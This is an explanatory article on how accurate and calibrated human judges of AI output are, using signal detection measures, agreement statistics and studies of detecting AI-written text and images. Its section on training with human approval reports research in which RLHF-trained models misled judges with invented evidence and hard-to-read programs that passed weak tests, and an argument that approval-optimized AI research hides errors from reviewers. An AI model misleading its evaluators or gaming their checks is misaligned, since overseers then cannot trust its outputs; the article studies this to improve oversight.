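# Keeping human judges of AI output accurate and calibrated as AI systems improve

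## What makes a human judge of AI output accurate and calibrated?

Developers of AI systems need to know how good their systems' output is. A computer program can check a sum more easily than a treatment plan or a legal memo, so developers and outside researchers also ask people to evaluate output. Each person, called a judge, reads what an AI system, called the generator, produced and gives a verdict. Many such verdicts together make up the generator's score.

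Measuring a judge's errors requires ground truth, meaning the right answer to each test item, known independently of the judges being tested. A judge is accurate if their verdicts match the ground truth, and calibrated if they are right about as often as they expect to be. Neither quality guarantees the other, and a judge may lose both when a better generator replaces the one they are used to.

### The jobs judges do

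Human judges are often asked to choose the better of two answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare work by OpenAI's and other companies' models with work by professionals in 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation received a request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts considered correctness, but often also structure, style and format, so their verdicts were partly preferences, which have no ground truth.

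Grading against a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance, leaves judges less room to rely on taste. For *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about pancreatic cancer, two oncology fellows each graded 424 criteria across 40 questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026) divides each Chinese clinical case into 30 yes-or-no criteria. However, a judge using a rubric has nowhere to record a serious fault that the rubric's writer did not foresee.

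Other judges hunt for flaws directly, marking the passage where something is wrong and naming the kind of error. This is hard. The researchers behind *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 such marks made by people and judged only 45.3% of them correct. They noted that the quality of crowdworkers' marks varied even when the workers had passed a qualification task. (The recheck was itself a human judgment, so the figure is one group's opinion of another's work.)

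Researchers also use human judges' labels to check automated graders, which are language models that grade other models' output. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a panel of physicians labelled answers as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Nine language models then graded the same 3,800 sets of five answers under the same criteria. In a design like this, a physician's mistake counts against every automated grader that got the item right.

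### One judge, 100 answers

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, 40 of which contain a flaw. The judge flags 34 of the flawed answers and 6 of the 60 sound ones.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Sound answers | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are flawed, here 40%. The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of flawed outputs that the judge flags, here 34 of 40, or 85%. The false-flag rate (one minus specificity) is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 34 plus 54 out of 100, or 88%.

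Accuracy is the easiest of these figures to quote, but also the easiest to misread, because it depends on how common flaws are. If the same judge reviews 1,000 answers of which only 50 are flawed, with unchanged catch and false-flag rates, accuracy is about 90%. A judge who flagged nothing would score 95%. The judge's flags also become less reliable, because the judge catches about 43 flawed answers but wrongly flags 95 sound ones, so more than two thirds of the flags are mistakes. When flaws are rare, an evaluation program therefore can't use accuracy alone to distinguish a careful judge from a lazy one.

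A "false positive" is a wrong "yes", but studies differ on what "yes" means. In the example above, it is a sound answer that the judge flagged. In fingerprint work, it is usually a declared match between prints from two different people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), an analysis of people deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Letting an AI's error through is therefore a false alarm in that paper and a miss in the 100-answer example.

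### Agreement, and how it misleads

Often nobody knows the ground truth, so researchers instead measure agreement, which is how often judges give the same verdict. If two judges give the same verdict on 70 of 100 items, their agreement is 70%.

Some of that is luck. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the usual correction, Cohen's kappa, with two people who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One calls 30 of them statements, the other 40, and they agree on 70 items in all. If each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of items. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the pair achieved:

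κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates. If 95% of items belong to one category, two people labelling at random in that proportion agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

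Agreement among judges of AI output varies widely with the task. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, selected criteria about facts, quantities and structure, and its human raters agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. Its automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time, against 57.6% expected by chance (kappa 0.91). In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judging whether a response broke a rule agreed on 88.9% of items (kappa 0.76). Patwardhan and colleagues' experts agreed 71% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders independently scoring the same answer came within ten percentage points of each other in only 46.7% of pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges gave the same label to roughly a quarter of the items.

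Low agreement reveals errors, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. High agreement proves much less, because two observers may share a prejudice "while still being objectively wrong", as Artstein and Poesio put it. If a second judge in the 100-answer example missed the same 6 flawed answers as the first and wrongly flagged the same 6 sound ones, agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 1, yet each judge would have made 12 mistakes.

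In 2004, three FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators, linked to the Madrid train bombings, to an American named Brandon Mayfield. A fourth examiner, appointed by the court, agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in detention before the FBI withdrew the match; the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man. A 2006 review by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that as many as ten details of the print corresponded to Mayfield's, an extraordinarily rare resemblance.

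The four errors had common causes. A computer had searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest candidates, and the Inspector General pointed out that such a search turns up the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. The later FBI examiners also knew what the first had concluded, and an international panel of fingerprint experts described their work as "tainted" by that knowledge. Extra verdicts add much less when the judges face the same misleading item or have heard each other's answers.

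### Discriminability and threshold

Catch rate and false-flag rate should be considered together, because a judge can raise the catch rate just by flagging more answers. Signal detection theory, a model from the study of perception, separates a judge's readiness to flag from the ability to distinguish flawed answers from sound ones. It assumes that each answer seems faulty to the judge to some degree, and that the judge flags any answer that seems faulty enough to exceed a threshold. Flawed answers seem more faulty on average, but some sound answers seem worse than some flawed ones.

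Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The standard formula, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to decisions by language models, becomes for a judge of AI output:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-flag rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For the judge above, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.3. A judge who guesses has equal catch and false-flag rates, so their d′ is zero. The criterion c measures the threshold and is minus half the sum of the two z values. For the first judge, c is about 0.12, and the positive sign means that the judge leans slightly towards passing answers.

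Now let this judge's threshold move while the ability to tell good from bad stays fixed:

| Readiness to flag | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Accuracy at 40% prevalence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 95% | 25% | 83% | 2.3 |
| As in the example | 85% | 10% | 88% | 2.3 |
| Flags reluctantly | 60% | 2% | 83% | 2.3 |

Someone who saw only the catch rates would rank these as three judges of very different skill. They are one judge in three moods.

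A small shift in a judge's decision threshold can greatly change the strength of a judgment as evidence. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a signal detection model to data from fingerprint examiners, who judge whether two prints came from the same finger. At the threshold those examiners used, a declared match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same source as for prints from different sources. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation cut that ratio to about 250, and each further quarter roughly halved it again. Thompson argues that examiners' thresholds may well shift without their noticing, for example when they learn that a suspect has confessed.

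The distinction also helps in interpreting experiments. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to spot AI-generated images from a training set of 50 AI images and only 7 real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36, which means they got better at telling AI images from real ones. Training on such a lopsided set might also have made them answer "AI" more often, but their criterion moved by only 0.12, a shift small enough to be chance. If only the criterion had moved, clearer instructions about when to flag an image might have been enough to correct it.

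The formula assumes that the two groups of impressions have equal spread, but the spreads were unequal in Thompson's fitted model for fingerprints. The formula also can't be used with rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so small tests need a correction.

### Calibration

Calibration, unlike these figures, depends on the judge's confidence. A judge is calibrated when stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right, so about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct. The judge in the example is right 88% of the time and would be overconfident if he or she claimed certainty every time.

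A common way to score such statements comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), then averaging over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives a 90% chance that an answer is flawed scores 0.01 if it is flawed and 0.81 if it is sound. Brier added the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores range from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, most people now count only one outcome, so scores range from 0 to 1.

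On that scale, the judge who always claims certainty scores 0.12, because each of the 12 mistakes adds one point and the total is divided by 100. If the same judge gave the same verdicts but claimed 88% confidence in each, the score would improve to about 0.106. Brier wanted the score to give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed.

The Brier score mixes calibration with skill, though, and a judge can be calibrated without being skilled. A judge who read nothing and gave every answer in this set a 40% chance of having a flaw would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but couldn't tell good answers from bad. It therefore makes sense to look at calibration and d′ together.

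Confidence ratings can also partly replace the "inconclusive" verdict, which experts give when they cannot tell. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, recommend that firearms examiners rate their confidence in every judgment instead. These ratings give a measure of discriminability, whereas inconclusive verdicts leave it unclear whether the items were too poor to judge or the examiner was unsure.

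### Three ways to test an expert

All these measures except agreement require items with known answers, and it matters whether the expert knows that an item is a test. In an announced proficiency test, for example, a firearms examiner receives one bullet from a known gun and four others, and reports which of the four came from that gun. In a blind test, someone slips an item with a known answer into the expert's ordinary work, and the expert takes it for real. An AI evaluation program could do this with a planted error, a flaw that someone inserts on purpose so that its presence and location are known.

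A black-box study measures experts' error rates from their answers alone. Researchers usually run one to learn how well a whole profession performs, whereas a proficiency test checks particular people or laboratories. Thompson warns against assuming that error rates from black-box studies apply directly to daily work, since participants may set their thresholds differently when they know researchers are watching.

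### Judging origin and judging quality

Much of the research on how people judge AI output tests judgments of origin, meaning whether people can tell that a machine made it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a hit means calling an AI teammate an AI, and a false alarm means calling a human teammate an AI. The interrogators in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, tried to distinguish responses by GPT-4 or GPT-5 from responses by people. They did better than chance, though their sensitivity differed markedly between the two models.

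In both studies, d′ measures how well judges tell machine answers from human ones, not whether they would notice a wrong drug dose. Recognizing a machine's answer doesn't tell a judge whether it is correct, since an obviously mechanical answer can be right and a dangerous one can pass for a doctor's. Evaluation programs mostly need judges to assess whether an answer is correct or good.

Judges' guesses about who produced a piece of work can affect how they grade it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files their experts compared, but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself, so the experts may have guessed whose work they were grading. A judge who recognises an AI's style and distrusts AI may flag its work more readily, which raises both the catch rate and the false-flag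 rate and leaves d′ unchanged.

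## How does judges' accuracy change as AI systems improve?

Judges whose skills haven't changed can still become less accurate when a new AI system arrives, because its output differs from the output they learned on. Researchers can measure this most easily when judges are asked whether a person or a machine made something, since the researchers already know where each item came from. Changes in how well people judge quality are harder to track, because someone first has to establish the right answers.

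### Telling AI text from human text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowdworkers to read five short texts each (stories, news articles or recipes) and say whether a person or a machine had written them. The machine texts came from two early OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3. Workers who read a mix of human and GPT-2 texts were right 57.9% of the time. Those who read a mix of human and GPT-3 texts were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

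The fall was steepest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Workers also became readier to call a story human, which would have lowered their catch rate by itself. However, the published rates imply that d′ fell from about 0.6 to roughly zero, so the workers who faced GPT-3 had no ability to separate the stories, whatever their threshold. (Different people judged the two models, so this is a difference between groups and not a decline in anyone's skill.)

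The workers seem to have failed because they focused more on form than on content. In a sample of 150 of their explanations, Clark and colleagues found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, as about content. One worker believed that AI usually had terrible grammar, but that belief no longer helped because GPT-3 wrote fluently.

People who often write with AI do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read 300 English nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI model wrote a counterpart to each of those articles with the same title and subtitle and a similar length. The readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of explanation for every article, and nobody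 told them which verdicts were wrong.

GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. Five readers who often used AI for tasks such as editing and copywriting caught 92.7% and mistook only 3% or 4% of the human ones for AI.

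The same five experts then judged the other batches. The second batch included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, and the third included paraphrased articles by GPT-4o. The fourth included articles by o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, and the last included o1-Pro articles disguised to evade detection. Russell and colleagues found that the experts' majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles, which was written by o1-Pro.

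The experts' individual results varied much more. Each cell below shows the share of AI articles the expert caught and, in brackets, the share of human articles the expert wrongly called AI.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| Expert 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
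| Expert 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Expert 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Expert 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |

Expert 3 caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-Pro. This expert took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. o1-Pro's articles often used contractions and colloquial phrases, and lacked the stiff formality that might have identified them as AI-written. Expert 3 mentioned formality in two thirds of the explanations for o1-Pro's articles but never in those for the second and third batches, so someone checking the earlier explanations for weaknesses would have missed this one.

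Part of the fall came from a shift in threshold, since Expert 3 called almost everything human. But d′ also fell, from about 3.5 in the third batch to about 1.2 in the fourth (after a standard correction for rates of 0%). These figures are rough because there were only 30 articles of each kind, but the drop is too large to explain by chance.

The other four experts caught 95% of o1-Pro's articles on average, about as many as before. One judge's method failed on the new model, but judges didn't get worse in general. The panel's majority verdict caught 29 of the 30 articles, so evaluators who recorded only that verdict would have had no reason to retest anyone.

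Expert 2 had a milder problem with Claude. The expert looked for words that AI overuses, but had never used Claude and didn't know which words it favored. The expert's catch rate fell to 80% and the false-flag rate rose to 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a rival to GPT-4o, not its successor, so judges may need retesting when a program adds another company's model as well as when a model gets an upgrade. Three other experts who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles.

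Losing a cue does less harm to a judge who has others. Only Expert 1 noticed that AI models often gave invented people the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Although o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people instead, Expert 1 still identified 29 of its 30 articles as AI-generated.

### How much depends on the generator

More recent studies have found large differences between generators of about the same age. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus*, gave eight urologists 60 abstracts describing 15 published studies. Each study had its original abstract and three that AI models wrote from the paper's text in April 2026. The urologists recognized 56.8% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written, 50.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 40.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. They also attributed 37.6% of the human abstracts to AI,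 only slightly below the rate for Claude's.

Detection rates for images vary even more between generators. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See*, showed 136 lay people the kind of photographs people submit in consumer disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Half of the photographs each person saw were real, and the rest came from six image generators. Participants caught 93.0% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

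Tan and colleagues' participants wrongly flagged only 35.8% of the real photographs, which suggests that they still had some ability to tell the difference. Tan and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in calling the lower figure indistinguishable from chance.

Peer reviewers in another study could not tell altered images from authentic ones. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested 24 researchers with doctorates and more than five years' experience. The reviewers looked at 104 images, which were either western blots (which show proteins as dark bands) or photographs of tumors grown in laboratory animals. Half were authentic. The other half were versions that ChatGPT Images 2.0, an OpenAI image generator, had altered to make the experiment appear to have a different result. The reviewers flagged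 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the authentic ones.

The table puts the three studies on a common scale. In each, a catch is an AI-made or AI-altered item that the judge recognized as such, and a false flag is an authentic item that the judge attributed to AI. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from pooled rates.

| Judges and material | Generator | Catch rate | False-flag rate | d′ |
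|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, evidence photographs | Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 35.8% | 1.8 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 35.8% | 0.7 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 35.8% | 0.3 |
| Urologists, abstracts | GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 37.6% | 0.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 37.6% | 0.1 |
| Peer reviewers, biomedical images | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |

An overall accuracy figure for "detecting AI" would mean little, because it would depend mostly on which generators the researchers picked. For the same reason, passing a test on one company's output doesn't show that a judge can assess another's.

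These results are weaker evidence of how accuracy changes over time. People caught fewer images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image than from the older Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, but Google designed the older model for speed, so age was not the only difference. Luo and colleagues tested only one generator, so their study can't compare older and newer ones, and they discarded its failed attempts, so their reviewers saw only the successful forgeries. In a study of faces from five generators, the newer images were no harder to spot than the older ones.

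Still, the biomedical study resembles the work of an evaluation program more than the other studies do, because a reviewer who accepts an altered western blot is accepting a false finding.

### Finding flaws in better work

A generator can lower a judge's overall catch rate just by making fewer obvious errors. Suppose an older generator's answers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a judge catches 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. The judge catches 82 of the 100 errors. On the same questions, a newer generator makes 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. If the judge catches the same share of each kind as before, the judge now catches about 16 of the 30 errors.

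The catch rate has dropped from 82% to 52%, although the judge hasn't changed and the generator has improved. Slightly fewer flaws slip through than before, about 14 instead of 18. But the judge used to find most of what was wrong and now finds about half, so the judge's flags have become a poorer guide to how many flaws remain. (Flaws have also become rarer, which can change how carefully people look for them.)

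The example assumes that people miss small errors more often than large ones, and an experiment in *EduPanel* (2026) supports this. Researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. They also wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished wrong ratings from correct ones, was therefore about 0.7 for the smallest errors and 1.4 for the largest.

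Machine translation provides a longer record of judges struggling with good output. In 2018, a team used ratings from bilingual crowdworkers to claim that its Chinese–English system had matched human translators of news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objected that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers had tested them on older, weaker systems. Crowdworkers who can recognize a garbled translation may not be able to distinguish a good one from a very good one.

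*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of judges can matter. Professional translators evaluated ten English–German and ten Chinese–English sets of translations, mostly from a 2020 competition between translation systems but with some by human translators. They read the translations in the context of the full document, marked each error and graded its severity. The competition's own rankings came from crowdworkers for Chinese–English and a mix of researchers and translators for English–German. For English–German, the professionals' ranking had little in common with the competition's. For Chinese–English, the translations the professionals preferred tended to rank lower in the competition.

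The two groups had used different methods, which might explain some of the disagreement. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and professionals rate the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. For English–German, the crowdworkers rated the ten almost equally, with average scores from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16.

The crowdworkers also seemed to prefer literal translations. Linguists produced one of the English–German translations by rewording an existing human version as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, behind the two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. The crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, and the competition's judges ranked it last.

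The study doesn't prove that the crowdworkers' accuracy had fallen, because it didn't also test them on older systems. The professionals' verdicts can also be disputed, since they are careful opinions and not ground truth. But if crowdworkers can barely see a difference that professionals find large, their ratings will at some point stop reflecting progress, and people who rely on those ratings may conclude that the systems have stopped improving.

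*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with stronger systems. It used English–Russian translations by the seven best systems in the 2024 competition, plus one human translation, and compared the competition's original annotations with two new sets. In-house evaluators, who had good English but not necessarily any translation experience, produced one set using nearly the same method as the competition. Thirteen professional translators produced the other using a more detailed method.

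| Judges | Median time per paragraph | Errors marked per paragraph | Groups of systems they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The competition's annotators found no statistically significant differences among seven of the eight translations, including the human one, while the professionals found differences between almost all the translations. Based on the professionals' judgments, Popov and colleagues suggest that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent, a distinction that one overall score would not show.

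Judges who mark more errors aren't necessarily more accurate. *LLMs as Span Annotators* rechecked marked passages and found that fewer than half of the human marks were correct, and nobody rechecked the marks in this study. But careless marking would have blurred the differences between systems, and the slower judges' marks made them clearer, so those judges were probably responding to real differences. The study can't separate the effect of skill from that of time, since the more qualified groups also spent longer. It does show that the method matters less than one might expect, because the in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the competition's annotators while following almost the same instructions.

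### When systems train on human approval

Judges' verdicts can also change the systems being judged, because many developers train on those verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers use the results to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve of. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training can make such answers more common.

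Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes judges less accurate. Judges evaluated the output of small language models before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers. In the reading comprehension task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice.

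Training raised the judges' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting, but barely made the outputs more correct. The judges' error rate also rose.

| Setting | Judges' error rate, before → after | Catch rate for wrong outputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts about this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
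| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The paper reports false positive rates, meaning how often a judge accepted a wrong output as correct. The catch rates above are 100% minus those rates, which cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first setting, the judges did worse after training than they would have by guessing at random.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. In the reading task, the judges used their full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The effect was also widespread rather than caused by a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the model was trained.

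The judges' comments and the outputs suggest that, after training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier version had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. They also suggest that the programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own test cases, which the faulty programs often passed. This matches the training, which rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because judges in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

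*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a post on the blog track of a machine learning conference, describes serious problems in the code for this experiment. In the reading task, the training process cut the passages so short that roughly 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. Training therefore couldn't reliably reward correct answers, but it could still reward persuasive ones.

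Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the full passages, in the setting that used general user preferences. They also switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left accuracy at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, which seems to have depended on several details of the setup.

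Wen and colleagues responded that the limits on information were deliberate, because real judges often can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but as Chandna and colleagues point out, the paper didn't mention these limits and presented its training as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human part of the study, and they don't dispute that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. After their critique, the original paper can no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF leads people to accept more wrong answers, or any estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial system. It still supports the narrower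 conclusion that judges can become much less accurate, without any change in their effort, when training rewards approval and a model has little chance of learning the right answers.

Commercial developers don't usually hide the question's source text from their models, but a model may still have little chance of learning the right answer because the question is too hard for it or the people rating its answers don't know the answer either. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this will be common when AI systems do research on AI safety. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether we can learn anything about a larger model from an experiment on a small one.

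They give several reasons why reviewers may find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
- AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
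- Some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all.
- AI systems can produce far more work than people, so reviewers may have to rush.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also write to please their reviewers, but think that training optimizes AI systems for approval more strongly. One could also object that science has always contained errors that reviewers missed, and that later experiments have exposed many of them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in AI safety, the error may come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

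The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are relatively easy to catch. The disagreement is over whether developers can fix errors faster than training hides them. Answering that would require repeatedly testing reviewers on research tasks with known answers.

### Three causes of change

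Judges' accuracy can fall because the remaining flaws are subtler, because a cue they relied on has vanished, or because training has optimized the generator against them. A program that tracks only the catch rate may not be able to tell these causes apart. In the example above, the older generator had 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones. If training on approval disguises 50 of the obvious flaws instead of fixing them, the judge faces 30 obvious flaws and 70 subtle ones, and catches about 50%. That is almost the same catch rate as for the generator that had improved at the task, but about 50 flaws now slip through instead of 14.

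The best-supported explanation for lost accuracy is that the cues judges rely on disappear as models improve. Russell and colleagues tested the same people on successive models, knew the right answer for every article, and could trace the collapse in Expert 3's accuracy to a particular habit. The model that caused it was an ordinary commercial release. Clark and colleagues' workers, who looked for bad grammar in fluent text, seem to have made a similar mistake. However, both studies asked people to judge whether a human or an AI wrote the text, and in Russell and colleagues' study, which has the stronger evidence, accuracy collapsed for only one expert in five. People judging quality could easily have the same weakness, for example by treating a confident tone or a neat layout as a sign of careful work, but these studies didn't test for it.

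Judging subtler flaws is closer to what evaluation programs do, but the evidence on it is less direct. The experts in *EduPanel* missed small errors more often than large ones, and the translation studies found that hurried or less skilled judges overlooked differences that professionals could see. None of these studies followed the same judges from a weaker generator to a stronger one.

Wen and colleagues did make that comparison for optimization against the judge, with known answers and the same judges before and after the model's training. Their study would be the strongest evidence of the three, but the training was not realistic, so it shows only that the effect can happen. Nobody yet knows how often it does. Optimization against the judge may also be the hardest of the three to correct. A judge who has lost a cue can study the new model's output, and a judge who misses subtle flaws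 may do better with more time. But if developers keep training on the judge's verdicts, the generator can adapt to whatever the judge learns.

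## Why can judges stay confident after their accuracy has fallen?

A judge can become much worse at finding flaws and still be right more often than before. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 outputs from an older system are flawed. The judge catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A newer system produces only 30 flawed outputs per 1,000, but their flaws are harder to see. The judge catches 30% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones.

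| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 400 | 30 |
| Flawed outputs the judge catches | 340 | 9 |
| Flawed outputs the judge approves | 60 | 21 |
| Sound outputs the judge wrongly flags | 60 | 29 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 88% | 95% |
| d′ | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Score for approving everything | 60% | 97% |

The judge's accuracy has risen from 88% to 95%, but approving every output without reading it would now score 97%. The judge's flags are also much less reliable, with 9 of 38 correct compared with 340 of 400 before.

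Fewer flawed outputs now get past the judge, 21 instead of 60, so someone who only wants to protect users is better off with the newer system and the weaker judge. But a developer who wants to find and fix the remaining flaws is worse off, because most of the outputs the judge flags are sound and the judge misses most of the flawed ones.

The judge may have no reason to feel less confident. A judge who felt 95% sure of every verdict on the newer system would be calibrated overall, since 95% of those verdicts are right. But on the flawed outputs, the same judge would still feel 95% sure while being wrong 70% of the time.

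In this example, the judge became less able to tell flawed outputs from sound ones and also less ready to flag anything. If only the readiness had changed, with the false-flag rate falling to 3% and d′ staying at 2.3, the judge would still have caught about 67% of the flaws. Subtler flaws and lost cues can explain the loss of ability, while the judge became less ready to flag because flaws have become rare.

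### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later researchers found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as difficult to reduce.

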